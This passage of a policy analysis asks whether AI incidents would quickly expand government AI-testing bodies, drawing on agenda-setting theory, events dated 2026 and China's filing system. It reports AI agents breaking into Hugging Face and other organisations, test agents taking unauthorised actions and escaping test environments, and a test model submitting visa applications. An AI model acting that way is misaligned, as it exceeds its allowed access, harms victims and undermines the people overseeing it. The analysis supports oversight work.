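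A focusing event, such as a disaster, can open a policy window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland made this idea more precise by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A potential focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field.

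An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a new policy. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, warns that there is no guarantee of any change. He also accepts that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until they have observed its effects, and he looks for those effects over the following two years.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the quiet periods with their theory of punctuated equilibrium. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises their idea of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Policy changes little until the monopoly breaks down, and then it can change a lot. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues later found a similar pattern in public budgets, where most annual changes are tiny but very large ones, some of them cuts, are more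 common than a normal distribution would predict.

### An incident before the worst outcomes

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI would go from apparently safe to catastrophic with little in between. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is now less likely, partly because AI abilities are uneven and progress may be gradual. A model could be capable enough to attempt something harmful but too clumsy to succeed or hide the attempt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably fit this description.

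Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a mistake that gave people time to stop it, so a disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They think such a disaster would probably not alert people to the danger of superintelligence.

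This objection is stronger against hopes for a ban on superintelligence than against hopes for larger testing bodies. An attack on a hospital by a fairly weak model could lead a government to hire evaluators, some of whom could later test stronger models. But the government might hire mostly cybersecurity specialists, who might not be able to tell whether a model was deceiving its developer.

### Recognising a warning shot

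*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong essay, argues that to change minds, an incident must happen early enough for people to act on it, make a strong impression, be sudden and come as at least a partial surprise. People may get used to harm that builds up slowly, which the essay calls "frog boiling".

The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill was sudden, and television showed oil-covered wildlife in a landscape viewers thought of as pristine. Birkland wonders whether the same spill would have had as much influence 20 years earlier, when such pictures were harder to broadcast. An AI crisis might have less influence for a similar reason, since there is little to film when an AI agent copies itself between servers.

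Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes the more basic objection that people may not interpret an incident as a warning shot. Since the worst did not happen, they can disagree about whether it was a warning or a minor bug that a developer can easily fix. His example is the reaction to Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023.

One reply is that people can learn beforehand what to look for. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes that she understood the importance of AI as soon as she saw a computer talk. She had spent years working out what such an event would mean, so she had mostly changed her mind already. But *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) uses this story to argue against waiting for an incident. She thinks several warning shots have already failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

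An official investigation could establish what a model did and why, but it needs people who can read an AI system's records. A government therefore needs some technical capacity already to recognise the incident that, on this argument, would persuade it to build more.

### What officials conclude

Sputnik is the standard example of a shock that led a government to build technical capacity. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, uses it to argue that such events change institutions. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and NASA opened a year later. The launch suggested that the United States had fallen behind technically, so spending money on engineers and scientists was a natural response.

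Other shocks have had less predictable results. Birkland argues that large events become symbols that each side interprets to suit its goals. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its reactors, while Britain went ahead with plans for new ones. An AI incident, likewise, might not lead to a larger testing body.

After a crisis, officials might settle for assigning blame, such as by fining the developer or dismissing a regulator, and the public might then consider the matter closed. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists an apparent fix among the things that close a policy window.

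A government might also become more secretive, especially if the incident revealed a way to attack computer networks. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed from its website details of CAISI's testing agreements with three developers, without explanation, according to Transformer. A secretive testing body could still grow, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was any good.

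A ban on certain models would leave fewer to test, although the government would need inspectors to check that developers complied. If the ban slowed AI progress, it would also give testing bodies more time to grow. A ban could therefore help oversight as much as a large budget increase.

Security agencies could take control of AI oversight. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI there could increase its capacity. But an agency that wanted powerful AI for military use might be reluctant to report problems that would delay it.

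Finally, people might get used to incidents. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes and found significantly less interest in hurricanes during and after the Covid pandemic than in earlier ones. The study attributes the drop to misinformation, polarisation and the volume of information, so it is only indirect evidence of what a series of small AI incidents would do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar problem, which they call the Lemoine effect after a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People rightly dismiss a premature alarm, then keep dismissing the concern after it has become reasonable.

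A government seems most likely to expand its technical capacity if the incident shows that ministers did not know what a model could do, because hiring people who can find out is an obvious remedy. If the incident looks like the fault of a reckless company or a foreign spy, the government is more likely to punish those responsible or tighten security first.

### Money and authority within months

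Governments sometimes move very quickly. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites the Covid response, in which Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks, and the Manhattan Project, which did not begin in earnest until over two years after Einstein's letter to the president. Congress created a federal agency for airport security within ten weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and the agency hired tens of thousands of screeners within about a year.

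But opponents of a new policy can often win by delaying it. Birkland describes how they try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to concern about costs. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though Congress had been debating oil spill bills for more than a decade.

House rules can limit funding even when lawmakers want to spend more. Transformer reports that in June 2026 some House members tried to bring CAISI's authorised funding closer to $100 million a year. Their amendments were never formally introduced, because a House rule bars bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

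A president can act faster than Congress, as the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed. The executive can also move existing money between programmes. But a later president can reverse these decisions, so specialists may hesitate to leave a secure job for a post that might not last. Emergency powers could be available within days, while permanent funding could take another year.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

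In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that the government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democracies to form a coalition.

According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, none of these three things had happened by 21 May 2026. The government also had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, for such a project. A two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts graded the project "open" in mid-2026 because the deadline had not passed and national security agencies were becoming more involved.

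That grade is fair for the project, which could still begin by the end of 2028. The prediction about the mood in Washington looks partly right, given the alarm over Mythos and the new interest in Congress. Although the US government had restricted and delayed models by late 2026, it had not yet taken the leading role in developing them that Aschenbrenner expected.

Even if the project begins on time, it may do little for oversight. Its purpose would be to build superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner thinks careful evaluations and safety standards would be too slow for the period he describes. The government would also supervise its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

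### Competence in time

The airport screeners of 2002 needed only weeks of training, but AI evaluators take much longer to become useful. Under the earlier assumptions, it takes 26 months to get a useful evaluator into a new CAISI post, or about ten months if officials move existing money to fund it. A crisis might shorten both timelines, since officials could speed up clearances and Congress could pass an emergency budget. But the crisis would still have to come months before the government needed the new staff.

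A government can shorten this delay by preparing in advance. Cairney emphasises that once attention has suddenly turned to a problem, it is too late to develop a new solution. Politicians in a hurry choose from the plans and teams that already exist, which helps explain why Chatham House found that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms. NASA, for example, opened with about 8,000 staff, nearly all from an older aeronautics agency that already had its own laboratories.

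A larger team can also reach a given size sooner because it has more people to train newcomers. Suppose each experienced evaluator can train one newcomer in three months, after which the newcomer can train others. A team of 100 could reach the middle requirement of 230 in under four months, while a team of 20 would take more than ten. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that recruits are available and that trainers can neglect their testing work, which would be hard in a crisis.

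A government needs legal powers, security-cleared outside experts, secure computers and a procedure for investigating incidents. It also needs to agree on a single plan for expansion, because an opportunity for change can pass when no single alternative emerges, as the Commons Library notes. American lawmakers still disagree about whether CAISI should stay in its parent agency, become independent within the Commerce Department or move elsewhere. They could lose months to that argument after an incident.

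Money spent preparing for a crisis may look wasted in quiet years, and the next crisis may require different skills from those a government has developed. General resources such as secure computers and experienced managers reduce that risk because they are useful in most crises.

### How likely the whole chain is

A crisis leads to adequate oversight only if all five premises are true. The chance of that is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. If each is 80 per cent likely, the chance is about 33 per cent. If four are 90 per cent likely and one is 30 per cent likely, it is about 20 per cent.

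These examples assume a single incident, but there may be several. If each of five independent incidents had a 10 per cent chance of setting off the whole chain, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41 per cent. Real incidents would not be independent, because an early one might teach officials what to do next time or make the public harder to alarm.

The theories identify conditions that must be met for a crisis to bring rapid growth, but they can't establish how likely those conditions are. Birkland describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events only after their effects are known. The disasters he studied also involved hazards that changed slowly, whereas AI models may become much more capable while Congress is still debating the last incident. In Kingdon's theory, fear leads to policy change only if there is also a workable solution and politicians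 are willing to act. Anyone who predicts rapid growth after a crisis therefore has to explain who would propose it, who would pay for it and who would train the recruits.

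## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 did limited harm but pointed to larger dangers, so the year is an early test of the argument that a crisis would make oversight grow rapidly. The British government promised UK AISI another £120 million about three and a half months after the news that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The US government acted more often, with an executive order, temporary export controls, a voluntary accord with developers and a presidential task force, but CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year in November.

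### The first responses

The table gives the delay between an incident becoming public and the earliest government action with a known date.

| Incident | Became public | First government action | Delay in days | What changed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | April | UK AISI published its test findings | 6 | Public information |
| The same announcement | April | The White House set up a task force, and officials met bank chiefs | A few | Coordination |
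| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 16 July | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a statement in early August | About 20 | Statement only |
| Agents in UK AISI's own tests acted against real people or organisations | August | UK AISI reported it | 0 | Public information |
| An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health statistics website | September | Britain's AI minister cited the case on 12 October (the date of Australia's own response is not established) | 12 to 41 | Statement only |
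| AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web | October | Governments took websites offline on 22 October | Not known, probably a few at most | Emergency protection |

The short delays show that governments were paying attention, but they are weak evidence that capacity can grow quickly, because officials could take all these first steps with the staff and money they already had.

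The table also omits a longer delay, between an incident and the public learning of it. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* dates the Australian break-in to June, while The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it became public only in September. The Hugging Face case came out much faster because the victim noticed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

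A government can respond to a crisis only once it knows about it, and in both these cases officials depended on a company or a victim to find out what had happened and tell them. A larger testing body would not have changed that unless it could also see how developers were using their models internally.

### Mythos and the scramble in Washington

Mythos had dangerous capabilities, and the US government had to respond before anyone had used them to cause a disaster. IFP describes a hurried few days in which the White House assembled a task force from several agencies while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos.

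IFP was arguing for a larger CAISI, so it had a reason to stress the confusion. But its claim about the gap in CISA's access was specific, and the agency could easily have denied it. The gap also shows why access can be harder to increase quickly than attention. The White House could form a task force from officials already in their posts, but Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so an agency needed an arrangement with the company to examine it.

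Britain already had such an arrangement and a team that could use it. UK AISI, which had been preparing for more than two years, published test results within six days. Agencies that had not prepared in this way responded to the same event with an improvised meeting. This fits the view that in a crisis governments mostly use capacity they already have.

### Executive Order 14409

The first lasting American change came on 2 June, one to two months after the Mythos announcement, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order set up a voluntary system for models with advanced cyber capabilities. As the Federation of American Scientists describes it, the system has four steps:

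1. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed the classified threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. Participating developers make a covered model available to the government for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of other users.

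Thirty days would be a large improvement on the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. It is long enough to run existing tests, since METR typically needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation. But it is far too short to build a new test like Zero Energy, which took UK AISI five months. Thirty days is also the maximum, so the government may get less.

The federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what a partner does. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. That argument does not cover the criteria for trusted partners,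 which companies would need to know to apply.

The order improved access, at least on paper, and gave the decisive role to an intelligence agency, the NSA, instead of CAISI. This makes the American response harder to judge, because the NSA has a large technical workforce and a classified budget, and could have hired dozens of AI evaluators after Mythos without any public record. CAISI's budget shows only what happened to the main civilian testing body.

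### The block on Anthropic's models

The temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable went much further than the voluntary system. They are good evidence that the US government can restrict a frontier model within months of noticing a danger.

However, the block added no evaluators or money to CAISI. A government that can stop a release but cannot judge the model well may block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. The episode therefore suggests that governments can gain authority quickly in a crisis, but it does not show whether they can use it competently.

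### The agent incidents of the summer

The Hugging Face break-in was different because AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. METR found that about 700 agents took part, and they reached the platform's production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude had also breached other organisations' systems.

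The first British response was a statement that gave AI developers advice but no new duties. In it, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks and said that detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. He wanted developers to have strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected.

In August UK AISI reported that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions in about 8 per cent of the runs of one cyber challenge. This complicates the case for more testing, since a body that ran twice as many tests with the same containment could expect about twice as many such actions. TechRadar reports that in several of the year's incidents the agents were taking tests run by Irregular, an Israeli evaluation firm. Some of the money for larger testing bodies will have to go on safer test environments.

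By mid-October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Google and Meta had each disclosed one escape from a test environment. TechRadar reported that none of the companies had been punished.

### Later and larger responses

Governments took their more substantial measures in the autumn. The incidents overlapped, so no single starting date for measuring the delay is correct, but the most natural is 16 July, when the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed.

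| Response | Date | Days after 16 July | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 29 September | 75 | Developers promised internal controls and outside auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 80 | Senior officials took on coordination |
| British cyber measures | 12 October | 88 | Plans for incident response and possible legal changes |
| British Budget | 28 October | 104 | £120 million for UK AISI and £40 million for a new unit |
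| Meeting on the accord | 3 December | 140 | Developers accepted dates for some of their promises |

Seventy-five to 140 days is quick for a government, and much quicker than the Oil Pollution Act. But only one of the five measures put new money into a testing body, and none gave a government a new legal power over developers.

### The White House accord

The companies that signed the accord of 29 September committed to monitoring their models' capabilities through internal controls. They also promised to set up teams for this work, use independent auditors and have an independent committee supervise the teams (iDNES.cz, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, and the companies would try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or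 access technical systems in unintended ways".

That last promise closely matches the summer's incidents, so they probably shaped the accord. But the White House concluded from the incidents that companies should monitor themselves better. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

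The third premise of the crisis argument largely failed after these incidents. Officials noticed them, blamed AI systems for them and acted within 75 days, but most of the new capacity they asked for was inside the companies or at private auditors.

The accord could still improve oversight. Its signatories include Meta, which was not among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements in May. But in November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Without monitoring, officials would have to rely on what the companies and their auditors chose to report.

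### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he had started to call "super intelligence". It reports to him and his chief of staff. All four of its leaders have other jobs:

- Jay Clayton, the chair, is the director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission.
- Emil Michael is the under secretary of war for research and engineering.
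- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members agreed to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

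The most useful part of the plan is probably an early-warning system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, which Michael is responsible for building. The Australian case was not publicly reported for about three months, and the system could shorten such delays if companies used it. The force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

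It is less clear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. Ferguson's commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord. A company that made no public claims would be at less risk.

The force may also help build capacity indirectly. A director of national intelligence can bring intelligence agencies into the work, and the head of federal personnel could make specialists easier to recruit. But four senior officials with other responsibilities cannot test a model themselves, and a reporting system needs people who can read the reports. If each of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified led to a separate report, someone would have to decide which reports mattered.

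### The December meeting

On 3 December members of the force met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models;
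- announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates let outsiders partly check what had been a general promise, but they also left the companies only 28 days to hire an auditor. That is easy for OpenAI and Anthropic if their November agreements with outside evaluators count, but a company starting from nothing would struggle to find a competent auditor and give it meaningful access in that time. A company could therefore meet the deadline with an auditor that had barely begun work.

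At the meeting, the White House also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". A government needs its own experts to make that kind of judgement. Companies have reasons both to advertise the importance of their discoveries and to play down the danger, and officials without technical advice would have trouble telling which a company was doing.

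### Britain's October measures

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a set of measures on 12 October. The government would use frontier models to find weaknesses in its computer systems, and UK AISI would work with the NCSC and the digital department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations would report serious AI incidents and near misses.

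Some of this built on earlier work. Two pilot schemes had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These gains help a government protect itself and respond to incidents, but finding faults in a government website takes different skills from judging whether a frontier model will obey its developer.

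Narayan also confirmed that UK AISI was again testing the latest American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute had lost access after the White House's request in September and regained it through talks with the companies and the US government. The interruption lasted only weeks, but during that time the institute could not do part of its main job despite having over 100 technical staff, and a larger budget would not have fixed that.

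Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, told ITPro that the October measures included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, which would be the victims of an attack. Under that version, a hospital would have to tell the government if an AI agent broke into its computers, but the agent's developer might not.

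### The PHP flaws and the Budget

Ten days after Narayan's speech, governments and companies around the world took websites offline while they repaired the PHP flaws. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The NCSC worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to limit the damage.

The closures came too late to explain much of the Budget. The Treasury published its AI package on 24 October, only two days later, and governments normally settle sums of this size well before announcing them. The summer's incidents are a more plausible cause. The Straits Times reported the funding in the context of the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though the Treasury's announcement refers more generally to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats.

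The Budget on 28 October provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, in addition to the £120 million for UK AISI. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents, Professional Security reports. Its purpose is the best evidence that the summer's events influenced the spending, because few ministers would have seen a need for such a body a year earlier.

Most of the AI security money went to programmes other than UK AISI. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, puts the total at more than £415 million. That matches the sum of £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for UK AISI, £70 million for a centre to find cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" to improve the country's defences. The total therefore appears to leave out the £40 million for the new unit. Including that, UK AISI receives about a quarter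 of the money.

### What the British money could buy

The £120 million for UK AISI is on top of a planned £60 million a year until 2029/30. How much the institute can grow depends on how many years the extra money has to cover, which the announcements did not specify. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's extra money, but no period for UK AISI's.

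| If the £120 million covers | Extra money a year | Total annual budget | Technical staff, if they grow in proportion from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | 200 |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | 167 |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | 150 |

None of these cases reaches the middle requirement of about 230 technical staff. Spending the whole increase in one year would triple the budget, but the institute would probably struggle to recruit quickly enough, and few specialists would take a post with only one year's funding. The Treasury says the money will pay for testing, research and technical standards, so part of it may go on computing and grants instead of staff. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a later spending review, in which ministers could extend the increase or let it lapse.

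The new unit could make a noticeable difference. Spread over three years, £40 million would pay for about 50 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each per year, or fewer once the unit had bought computing power. The middle requirement includes only 20 incident investigators, so the unit alone could meet that part for Britain. That assumes the unit can hire experienced people without taking them from UK AISI. If half of its investigators came from the institute, Britain's total oversight staff would grow by far less than the number of people the unit hired.

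UK AISI's published staff figure showed no sign of new hiring by November. This is unsurprising, because a fast recruitment drive would still take longer than a few weeks. The figure is also only a minimum, so even 20 recruits would not change it.

### Why CAISI's budget did not change

In the United States, CAISI's annual allocation is $10 million, so £120 million (about $161 million at the exchange rate used earlier) would fund it for 16 years. By November, that allocation had not increased, even after Mythos, the summer's agent incidents and the PHP flaws. The president requested more for fiscal 2027, but did so before Mythos, so the request was not a response to these events.

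Several explanations are possible. Britain had a Budget scheduled for late October, when ministers could easily add money. The American fiscal year began on 1 October, but Congress often passes its spending bills months late, so a larger CAISI budget could still arrive in 2027. CAISI also had no permanent leader to argue for a larger budget, and the administration had less reason to request one because it preferred to rely on companies and auditors.

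A lack of support for CAISI outside the administration is a less convincing explanation. ABC News reports that by August even OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money, and members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments. This growing interest had not led to a larger allocation by November.

### How much the incidents explain

Britain offers the strongest evidence for a surge because its spending can be compared with an earlier written plan. In October 2025 the government intended to keep UK AISI's budget flat to 2030, but a year later it added the equivalent of two years' funding. The incidents are the most obvious explanation for the change.

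But other things had changed too. Britain had a new chancellor since the 2025 budget, and the government had broken up the department responsible for UK AISI. techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission. The models had also become much more capable, so ministers might have increased the funding even without a break-in. No comparable country had the same politics and the same models but no incidents, so these causes can't be properly separated.

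The overlap between the incidents causes a similar problem. By late September officials were reacting to Mythos, Hugging Face, the Australian case and many smaller disclosures at once. A single break-in might have led only to a statement, as the Hugging Face one did at first, and a budget increase may have required several within six months. Someone who expects a surge could also object that these incidents were too mild, since none caused deaths or lasting economic damage.

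Britain and the United States are also a small sample, and the EU and Australia may have reacted differently from both. The EU AI Office already had legal powers over developers, so the same incidents could have led it to start investigations instead of asking for money. Australia was a victim of one of the incidents but had far less influence over the American developer responsible.

The British case also covers only the first part of a surge, since the government has announced the money but not yet used it to hire and train evaluators. British research bodies have failed to spend large allocations before. If UK AISI took ten months to make a recruit productive, the first people hired with the Budget money would start useful work in about September 2027.

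## China's filing system as a case of rapid state review

Britain and the United States responded to the incidents of 2026 mostly with money, coordination and voluntary promises. China already had a compulsory review of AI services. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, about four times as many as at the end of 2024. Officials can test these services before the public uses them and can keep them offline, but the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and harm to consumers. The Chinese case is therefore much better evidence that a government can quickly get access to models than that it can quickly learn to assess dangerous ones.

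### The two layers

The algorithm filing, the older layer, began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), the rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. A provider must file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", official terms for the power to influence what many people think or do. Providers had ten working days after launch to file, so the filing recorded services already running.

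The interim measures on generative AI of August 2023 added a second layer. Article 17 told providers to carry out a security assessment and file under the existing 2022 rules. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that in practice the CAC built a separate and much more demanding procedure for generative AI offered to the public. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, who described the older filing as largely a formality and the newer one as several rounds of direct testing. The procedure was changing constantly, so some details may be out of date.

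A lighter procedure applies to an application that only calls a model the CAC has already accepted, for example through an API (a connection between two programs). Its provider registers with the local office and receives a launch number, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. The CAC calls the full procedure *bei'an* (filing) and the lighter one *dengji* (registration), but English-language reports often call both "registration".

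### One provider's path to launch

A company that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the Chinese public would normally first talk informally with its provincial CAC office. The rules do not require this, but Tech Jacks Solutions describes it as standard practice. The company would then complete the older algorithm filing, which typically takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. AppInChina sells help with such filings, so its estimate may not be typical.

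For the full filing, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets the required sizes and pass rates. The figures in the table come from CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

| What the company checks | Minimum check | Threshold |
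|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
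| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The standard's main text sets the 90 per cent pass rate and the 5 per cent limit on bad training data. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so providers may have some freedom in how they meet them.

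The 2,000 questions in the main question bank must cover 31 kinds of risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving political or illegal content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides what the other 870 cover. It must update the bank every month.

A chatbot can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. It may also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

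The company sends its documents to the provincial office, whose first review takes ten working days, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The company also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices then run their own tests or only forward the documents, and practice may differ between provinces. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the central CAC gives final approval.

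If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, though it could spend a long time repeating the process. After approval, the provincial office announces the filing and the central CAC adds it to the national list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

There is no reliable figure for how long a full filing takes. The algorithm filing and the first provincial review would together take about ten weeks if done one after the other, but central review and repeated testing add to that. The estimates for both steps come from firms that sell compliance advice.

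### The number of filings, 2023 to 2026

The CAC now publishes its totals about every two months. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* reports 302 full filings at the end of 2024, 238 of them new that year. That implies 64 by the end of 2023, less than five months after the interim measures took effect. The CAC added 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

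The 2026 figures come from two updates in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October totals come from the latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The March 2025 figure comes from China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and the August 2024 figure comes from Bit Wise.

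| Date | Full filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 (implied) | Not established |
| August 2024 | 190 | Not established |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | Not established |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

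Full filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, a 2.5-fold increase in two years. This monthly pace is a better comparison with growth in a testing body's staff than the fourfold increase in the running total since 2024, because a running total rises even when officials work no faster.

Local registrations have grown even faster, from 46 in January and February 2026 to 224 in September and October. The combined total of 2,200 full filings and local registrations greatly overstates how many models the CAC has examined, because each local registration relies on a model already on the national list. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that even the number of full filings does not match the number of models developed or the number of companies.

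### How the state reached this volume

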